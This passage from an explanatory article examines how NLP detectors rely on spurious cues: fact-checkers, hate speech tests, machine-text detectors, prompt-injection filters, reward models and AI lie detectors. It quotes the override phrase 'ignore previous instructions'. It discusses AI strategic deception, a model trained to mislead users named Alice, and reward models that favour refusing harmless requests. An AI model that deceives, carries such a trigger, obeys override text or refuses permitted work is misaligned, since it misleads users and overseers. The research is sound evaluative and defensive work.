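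Grunenwald and colleagues tested this with cues that arose in three ways: from the label, from a shared cause or from selection. They trained a single layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT. The cue had a different strength in each of two training environments and pointed the wrong way in the test data. This table shows how many points IRM gained over ordinary training on the reversed data, with the points it lost on familiar data in brackets:

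| Origin of the cue | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 55.5 (5.6) | 38.1 (4.1) | 58.1 (2.2) |
| Shared cause | 13.7 (3.6) | 45.5 (11.7) | 6.9 (2.2) |
| Selection | 17.7 (5.5) | 8.0 (4.5) | 49.2 (7.8) |

On the reversed data, IRM scored higher than ordinary training in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain was from 14.7% to 72.8%. On familiar data, IRM always scored lower, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

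These conditions are favourable because the researchers built the environments to expose the cue. If the cue is equally strong in both environments, the method cannot detect it and does no better than ordinary training, though a small difference was often enough to help. Real sources may differ in many ways but not in the cue that matters. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier NLI study that found little benefit when the environments were MultiNLI's natural genres, and better results when researchers built them to differ in a known cue.

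They also tried more realistic cues. In one test, the classifier had to use biographies to tell two professions apart, and the person's gender matched the typical gender for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed the association, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM. Attorneys and paralegals were the hardest pair to tell apart. IRM raised accuracy on them from 8% to 47%, which is still worse than guessing.

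The other test used film reviews with actors' names added. With a strong penalty, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading, but fell from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews without an added name. In this test, ordinary training would work better for a developer who expects the cue to be absent rather than misleading.

Freezing DistilBERT may have made the task easier for IRM. A fully fine-tuned model can fit almost every training example, which brings both the error and the penalty close to zero in every environment, much as in the first worst-group experiment with BERT. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a related result for a simplified model of the data. In that model, a classifier can behave ideally on nearly all the training data, and so have almost no penalty, yet act like an ordinary classifier on test data far enough from the training data.

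### Adding edited examples

Developers can also add counterfactual edits to the training data. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people edit texts just enough to change the label. For example, someone might change "the pizza was amazing" to "the pizza was greasy". If the training set includes both versions, "pizza" occurs once with each label and no longer predicts either. The same is true of every word the editor leaves unchanged, so nobody has to list the cues first.

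Edited training data only show the kinds of change that editors happen to make. If editors always replace adjectives, a classifier can learn to look at adjectives without learning what "not" does. Similarly, the subject-object swaps that Min and colleagues added to MultiNLI helped BERT much less with the subsequence and constituent heuristics. According to Ravuru and Srivastava, Joshi and He found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022) that the benefit depends on the type of edit. Editors' habits can also create new cues, as the SNLI workers' habits did, which is partly why Ravuru and Srivastava kept their own edited texts out of training.

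### What remains inside a debiased model

A debiased classifier might no longer detect the cue, or it might still detect it but rely on it less. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained probes to find out which. One probe was trained to predict from BERT's CLS vector whether every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise.

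They measured how easily the probe could learn this with a code length like the one Lovering and colleagues used. Sending 10,000 yes-or-no answers takes 10,000 bits without a classifier. If the probe's predictions reduce this to 2,500 bits, the compression is 4. Higher compression means that the information is easier to extract. These are some of the results for MultiNLI, with accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS where the hypothesis doesn't follow:

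| Version of BERT | Compression | Accuracy on HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with known overlap cues | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Reweighting with a very small BERT | 4.9 | 74.0% |

In the last row, the small BERT replaced the cue-only classifier, on the assumption that a model with so little capacity would mostly learn cues. Debiasing helped BERT reject incorrect hypotheses but also made word overlap easier to extract from its vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov found that stronger reweighting made overlap even easier to extract.

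The pattern has exceptions. The correlation between a method's success and the compression was positive in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset and negative in the other, and each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Debiasing may still have worked despite these results, because BERT may need to detect overlap to treat such pairs more carefully. But a developer who trains another classifier on a debiased model's vectors can't assume that they are free of the cue.

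Erasing information about cues from BERT's vectors doesn't work well either. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the directions that corresponded to BERT's confirmed cues. The HANS score rose only to 57.3%, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points. Word overlap and negation are spurious cues when a classifier treats them as sufficient evidence for a label, but readers also need to notice them when comparing two sentences.

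## How far to trust detectors that judge content

People act on the output of some classifiers, as when a moderator deletes a comment marked as hateful or a reader distrusts a claim marked as false. Developers of these detectors usually report how often the output matches the labels in a test set split off from the training data. A score of 95% is good evidence that the detector will match the labels about as often on more texts from the same source, if the same people label them. It is much weaker evidence of how the detector will perform on texts from elsewhere, and it doesn't show whether the detector uses the meaning of a text.

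### Checking facts without the claim

An automatic fact-checker gets a claim and some evidence, and has to decide whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested whether such systems need both. They used 13,581 claims from the website PolitiFact, which grades claims on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire!", and 5,069 from Snopes. The evidence for each claim was the text snippets from the top ten Google results, leaving out the site that had checked the claim. These are BERT's macro F1 scores:

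| Input | PolitiFact | Snopes | Trained on PolitiFact, tested on Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 | 0.273 |
| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 | 0.286 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.259 |

BERT scored highest at checking claims when it was given the snippets without the claim. Hansen and colleagues also removed the snippets one by one from the version given both the claim and the snippets, and its score hardly changed.

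Hansen and colleagues conclude that the models exploit a signal in the evidence instead of reasoning about the claim. Some of that signal may be legitimate. The claim was the search query, so many snippets probably repeat it, and a snippet that calls a rumour a hoax contains both the claim and the verdict. But a model that compares the claim with the evidence should score higher when it sees the claim, and BERT's score on PolitiFact fell by 0.067. Hansen and colleagues point out that searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same evidence. A model that ignores the claim would then have to give both the same verdict.

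The reverse problem, judging the claim without the evidence, occurs with FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that BERT scored 61.7% from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were refuted, as were 88% of those containing "failed to".

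BERT might also have learned some of the answers in pretraining, which included Wikipedia. To estimate how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler model on the claims. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its success came from patterns in FEVER itself.

They then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each of 239 FEVER pairs, so that every sentence occurs once with each label:

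| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | Supported | Refuted |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | Refuted | Supported |

As with the mirrored argument items, a classifier that ignores either input gets exactly half of the four pairs right. BERT scored 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims and 58.3% on the new data. The second score may be better than it looks because, according to the paper's results table, it covers only the new pairs and not the originals. A claim-only classifier that got an original pair right would get only one of the other three right, or 33%, so BERT was probably making some use of the evidence.

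How much the evidence helps depends on the dataset. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence added. On two collections of claims not written for a dataset, it did better without the evidence. One was MultiFC, from which Hansen and colleagues took their PolitiFact and Snopes claims.

### Deleting the evidence that a model cites

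Newer fact-checkers often use large language models, which may have learned the answer in training. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without evidence, and it gave a verdict on about half of them. They also had it write supporting, refuting or neutral documents to guide the search for evidence. About half of the evidence found with each type of document was unique to that type, yet the final verdicts stayed stable. The evidence may have had little effect on the verdicts, or the different sets of evidence may have supported the same correct verdict.

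A model's prior knowledge isn't always enough to judge a claim. In *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025), GPT-4o did poorly without outside data on claims about voting and about statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The paper's system, which searches for evidence, was 13 and 22 points more accurate when the researchers excluded claims for which it found no relevant evidence. Some of that gain may have come from excluding harder claims.

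Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested reliance on evidence more directly. A model gives its verdict on a claim and cites the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for up to four rounds. If $a_0$ is the accuracy with all the evidence and $a_r$ the accuracy after round $r$, the share that remains is

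$$g_r = \frac{a_r}{a_0}$$

A model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information", which brings $g_r$ close to zero. These are the results on FEVER:

| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Share left after one round | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
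| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with and without evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the highest score and the least dependence on evidence. After one round of deletions, the fine-tuned Llama still gave the original label for about 86% of the claims.

Much of this has a simpler explanation than the pretraining knowledge to which Deng and colleagues attribute it. They had left out all claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never trained the model to use that answer. It had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", which can often be done from a claim's wording. With just those two labels, RoBERTa had scored 79.1% on FEVER from the claims alone.

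For the last row of the table, the researchers trained the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once with the relevant sentences removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer. This lowered its FEVER score by half a point. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims that neither version had trained on, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence in Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and a model that went beyond them was right more often.

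### Hate speech, identity words and dialect

A detector of hate speech may learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of hate. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 functional tests for this and similar weaknesses. They based the tests on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, partly about what moderation systems get wrong. The tests contain 3,728 short texts, mostly made from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Each harmless text differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word.

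They tested BERT after fine-tuning it on two different collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows how often each gave the correct label:

| Text | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| "We are a group of [group]" | Harmless | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |
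| "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Quotes hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| All hateful texts | Hateful | 76% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
| All harmless texts | Harmless | 36% | 49% | 48% | 87% |

The first BERT classifier labelled almost four in five neutral mentions of a group as hateful. It handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so it wasn't simply matching bad words. SiftNinja classified every neutral mention correctly, but this means little because it hardly flagged anything.

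On ordinary test data, the two BERT classifiers had nearly the same macro F1, 70.8 and 70.3, but one was far worse at neutral mentions of groups. The first classifier was right on only 35% of the template texts about women, against 69% to 74% for the other groups, and the second was right on only 37% of those about disabled people. Someone choosing between them by macro F1 couldn't have known this. The two have the same architecture, so the training data must explain most of the difference between them.

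These results date from 2020 and early 2021, and the commercial products may have changed since. The texts average nine words and don't show how common each kind of mistake is on a real platform. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one specific weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages.

Dialect can become a cue in the same way. One of the tests includes a spelling of a racial slur that some Black Americans use as a friendly word. The first BERT classifier labelled 17 of 19 such texts correctly, while the other three systems got all 19 wrong. These texts test only one word, and a detector could also pick up on a dialect's grammar or other spellings. If annotators mistake a way of speaking for hostility, the detector learns their mistake, and the mistake will be scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same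 annotators. New labels from people who speak the dialect would expose the problem.

Correcting for identity words can also make a detector miss more toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two debiased versions of BERT on toxic comments. One used the cues from their own search, most of which mention identities, and the other used a list of insults. For all eight identities, the first version was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. A platform that wants to delete fewer harmless posts about a group may therefore have to let through more abuse of that group.

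### Machine-written text and a worked example

Detectors of machine-written text can learn to identify a text's topic or source instead of whether a machine wrote it. Suppose a developer collects human texts from news sites and machine texts from a chatbot answering science questions. A classifier can separate the two by topic and score well on a test set from the same collection. Having the chatbot write about the same subjects, at the same length and in the same format, removes the most obvious cues, but a detector could still learn patterns specific to that chatbot and fail on text from others.

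To see how much a change in a cue can matter, take a detector that flags every essay containing a bulleted list. Let $m$ be the share of essays that a chatbot wrote, $s$ the share of those with a list, and $f$ the share of students' own essays with a list. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = ms + (1-m)(1-f), \qquad \text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{ms}{ms + (1-m)f}$$

In the developer's test set, half of the essays come from a chatbot. Lists occur in 90% of those and in 4% of the students' essays. Then a teacher recommends ending essays with a list of key points, and 30% of students do so:

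| Essays from a chatbot | Students who use lists | Accuracy | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 93.0% | 96% |
| 50% | 30% | 80.0% | 75% |
| 10% | 4% | 95.4% | 71% |
| 10% | 30% | 72.0% | 25% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the third row, chatbot essays are rarer than in the test set, and accuracy goes up even though a larger share of the accusations are false. In the last row, three out of four flagged students wrote their own essays.

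Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured such effects on misinformation detectors. For instance, they made false posts mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive in the training data, then reversed this in the test data. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, a classifier built on DeBERTa scored 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size. On a collection about vaccines, the score fell only from 96.1% to 90.2%, and on one of general news it did not fall.

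The same manipulation worked with writing style, topic and how predictable the words are, though again not on every dataset. Wan and colleagues had to create the reversals by choosing which posts to include. In Pheme as a whole, true and false posts are similar in tone, so a detector trained on all of it would be less likely to learn tone as a cue. The figures show how badly a detector can do if a cue is linked to truth in its training data and that link later reverses.

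### Prompt filters that react to a word

Many applications place a small classifier in front of a language model to block prompt injections, texts that try to override the model's instructions. A typical attack contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but the word "ignore" also appears in harmless questions, such as a programmer asking "Can I ignore this warning?"

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to find words typical of attacks. They had GPT-4o mini write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the results by hand. Four open-source filters each classified fewer than 60% of the sentences as harmless. Li and Liu describe this as close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but a filter that never flags anything would score 100%, so the test is useful only together with a test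 on real attacks. Two other systems did well on the harmless sentences but missed more of the attacks.

To fix this, they first fed every word piece in the vocabulary to a trained filter, one at a time. No single word piece is an attack, so any piece the filter flags is a likely cue. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences by combining flagged pieces and added them to the training data. The resulting filter's average accuracy was above 83% across attacks, ordinary prompts and the 339 sentences.

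Newer systems make far fewer mistakes on this test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two safety classifiers flagged none of the sentences. Three others flagged sentences more often when they contained more trigger words. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three.

But progress on a published test may not carry over to other harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested filters on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. One filter with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of them. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for three filters they had trained, based on word counts, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. None could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts. The lowest rates at that F1 were between 23% and 28%.

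Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts that the researchers had written or selected in a similar way. Most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained, even with more added examples. A developer who fixes a filter and retests it on similar examples could easily miss these remaining errors. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary users would probably see a much lower rate of false alarms.

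### Models that score other models

Reward models for chatbots are harder to check because a "better" answer can mean different things. Ravuru and Srivastava found cues in RewardBench2 besides markdown headers and apologetic refusals. In the section on staying on topic, length and formatting were associated with the worse answer, and nine of the ten strongest cues were of these kinds rather than particular words. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed their tests.

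The study didn't test a reward model, but its results show how one could score highly without judging quality. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal always marked the preferred answer. A model that rewarded such refusals would do well there, but would also favour refusing harmless requests unless it learned otherwise from its data.

A user could test this by scoring two versions of the same answer, for example with and without headers, and by including harmless questions where refusing is the worse reply. Small biases matter more here than in most detectors, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well. If headers raise the score even slightly, the chatbot may learn to use them everywhere.

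### The missing labels for deception

Researchers also want to detect when an AI system deceives its users or developers. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has the examples needed to test such a detector properly. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an answer as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the system believes and what it is trying to do.

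Some misleading behaviour is just habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests it isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have a similar habit.

Role-play can also make dishonesty hard to judge. In one benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there was a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also included narration such as "I snap to attention". The benchmark's rule would count this reply as dishonest, although Gemini may have treated the prompt as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to send such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

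A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying.

Looking for known falsehoods instead of intent can avoid some of these problems. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them given in the role of a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested other researchers' probes for detecting lies or deception from a model's internal vectors.

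In the simplest test, the false answers followed a prompt that set up the character, and the true ones followed an ordinary prompt. A probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In a second test, both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. In a third, the true answer broke an instruction. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, are the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing:

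| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

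Scores close to zero in the last column mean that the older probes almost always ranked wrong answers as more truthful than correct ones. The probes apparently detected whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes with telling the truth.

The new probe was trained partly on questions where the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its 0.98 in the second test is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on characters. But other cues may remain. With a different language model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and two similar ones, yet scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of cues they haven't identified.

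Two further results make lie detectors' high scores harder to interpret. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated lies told on instruction from true answers almost perfectly, but barely recognized spontaneous lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites a finding that probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated, so the word "not" can cause errors in lie detectors too.

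### When a cue is good enough

A detector can be useful without understanding the text. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments are hateful, and a crude filter flags 400 of them along with 600 harmless ones. Moderators who read the 1,000 flagged comments would find 400 hateful ones, compared with about 50 in 1,000 random comments. The filter makes their work eight times as productive, whatever cues it relies on. But if the platform deleted everything the filter flagged, it would delete 600 harmless comments.

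Smith and colleagues make a similar point about deception, despite their doubts about testing. They think any detector that does better than chance could help, for example by alerting people to suspicious behaviour during safety tests.

Removing a cue can also make a detector worse on the kind of claims it already handles. When Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to claims that contradicted the cues in FEVER, BERT gained 3.3 points on their new pairs but lost 1.6 on ordinary FEVER claims. A detector that will only ever judge claims like FEVER's would therefore do better without the reweighting.

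Few users can count on that, though. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won the tournament. A model that treats "failed to" as a sign of a false claim would have been wrong before her victory and right after it. A model that relies on memorized facts would have been right at first and then wrong. Only a fact-checker that reads the current evidence can judge the claim correctly both before and after her win.

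Relying on a detector that uses cues is therefore easiest to justify when the texts change slowly, a person reviews each flag, and mistakes don't fall mainly on one group. It is hard to justify for a hate speech filter that deletes posts automatically, or for a reward model, whose use in training changes the answers it later has to score.

### What to ask for before relying on a detector

The most useful evidence is a test on texts from the setting where the detector will be used, labeled by people who know that setting. The developer should report missed cases and false alarms separately, at the threshold the user will use. The user also needs an estimate of how common real cases are, because with the same detector, 96% or 71% of flagged texts can be real cases depending on that number alone.

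Small tests can't rule out rare mistakes. If a filter flags none of $n$ harmless texts, the highest false alarm rate $r$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The test by Li and Liu included 113 texts with three trigger words. A detector that made no errors on those texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 2.6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a filter that handles 100,000 harmless prompts a day would block about 2,600 of them.

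A user should also check how well a much simpler system does on the same test. If a classifier that is given only the claim, or that only counts words, scores within a few points of the detector, the test can't show that the detector does anything more than the simpler system. Even a larger gap doesn't rule out shortcuts.

Paired examples come closer to showing what the detector uses. A fact-checker should be tested on the same claim with supporting evidence, with opposing evidence and with none. A hate speech filter should be tested on the same sentence naming different groups, and on the same group named in hateful, neutral and supportive sentences. Counterfactual edits that remove a suspected cue can then show how much the output depends on it. It helps if someone other than the developer writes these examples after training has finished, because the developer may otherwise have trained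 on very similar ones, as in Shire and Kim's experiment.

The developer should also report results on at least one source not used in training, preferably one with more recent texts. Argument detectors that did well on their own dataset often failed on others, and the same could happen with any detector discussed here. If the developer trained the detector several times, the user should see the worst run's results as well as the average, because runs with the same test score can differ greatly on difficult examples. The developer should also report separate scores for each group of people whom mistakes could harm.

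How far to trust a detector also depends on who labelled the data, what they saw and how often they agreed. Once the detector is running, someone should regularly label a random sample of new texts, including ones it didn't flag, because reviewing only flagged texts can't reveal missed cases. Nobody can yet label strategic deception by AI well enough to make this check reliable. If a deception detector flags a system, that is a reason to investigate, but the lack of a flag is very weak evidence that the system is honest.
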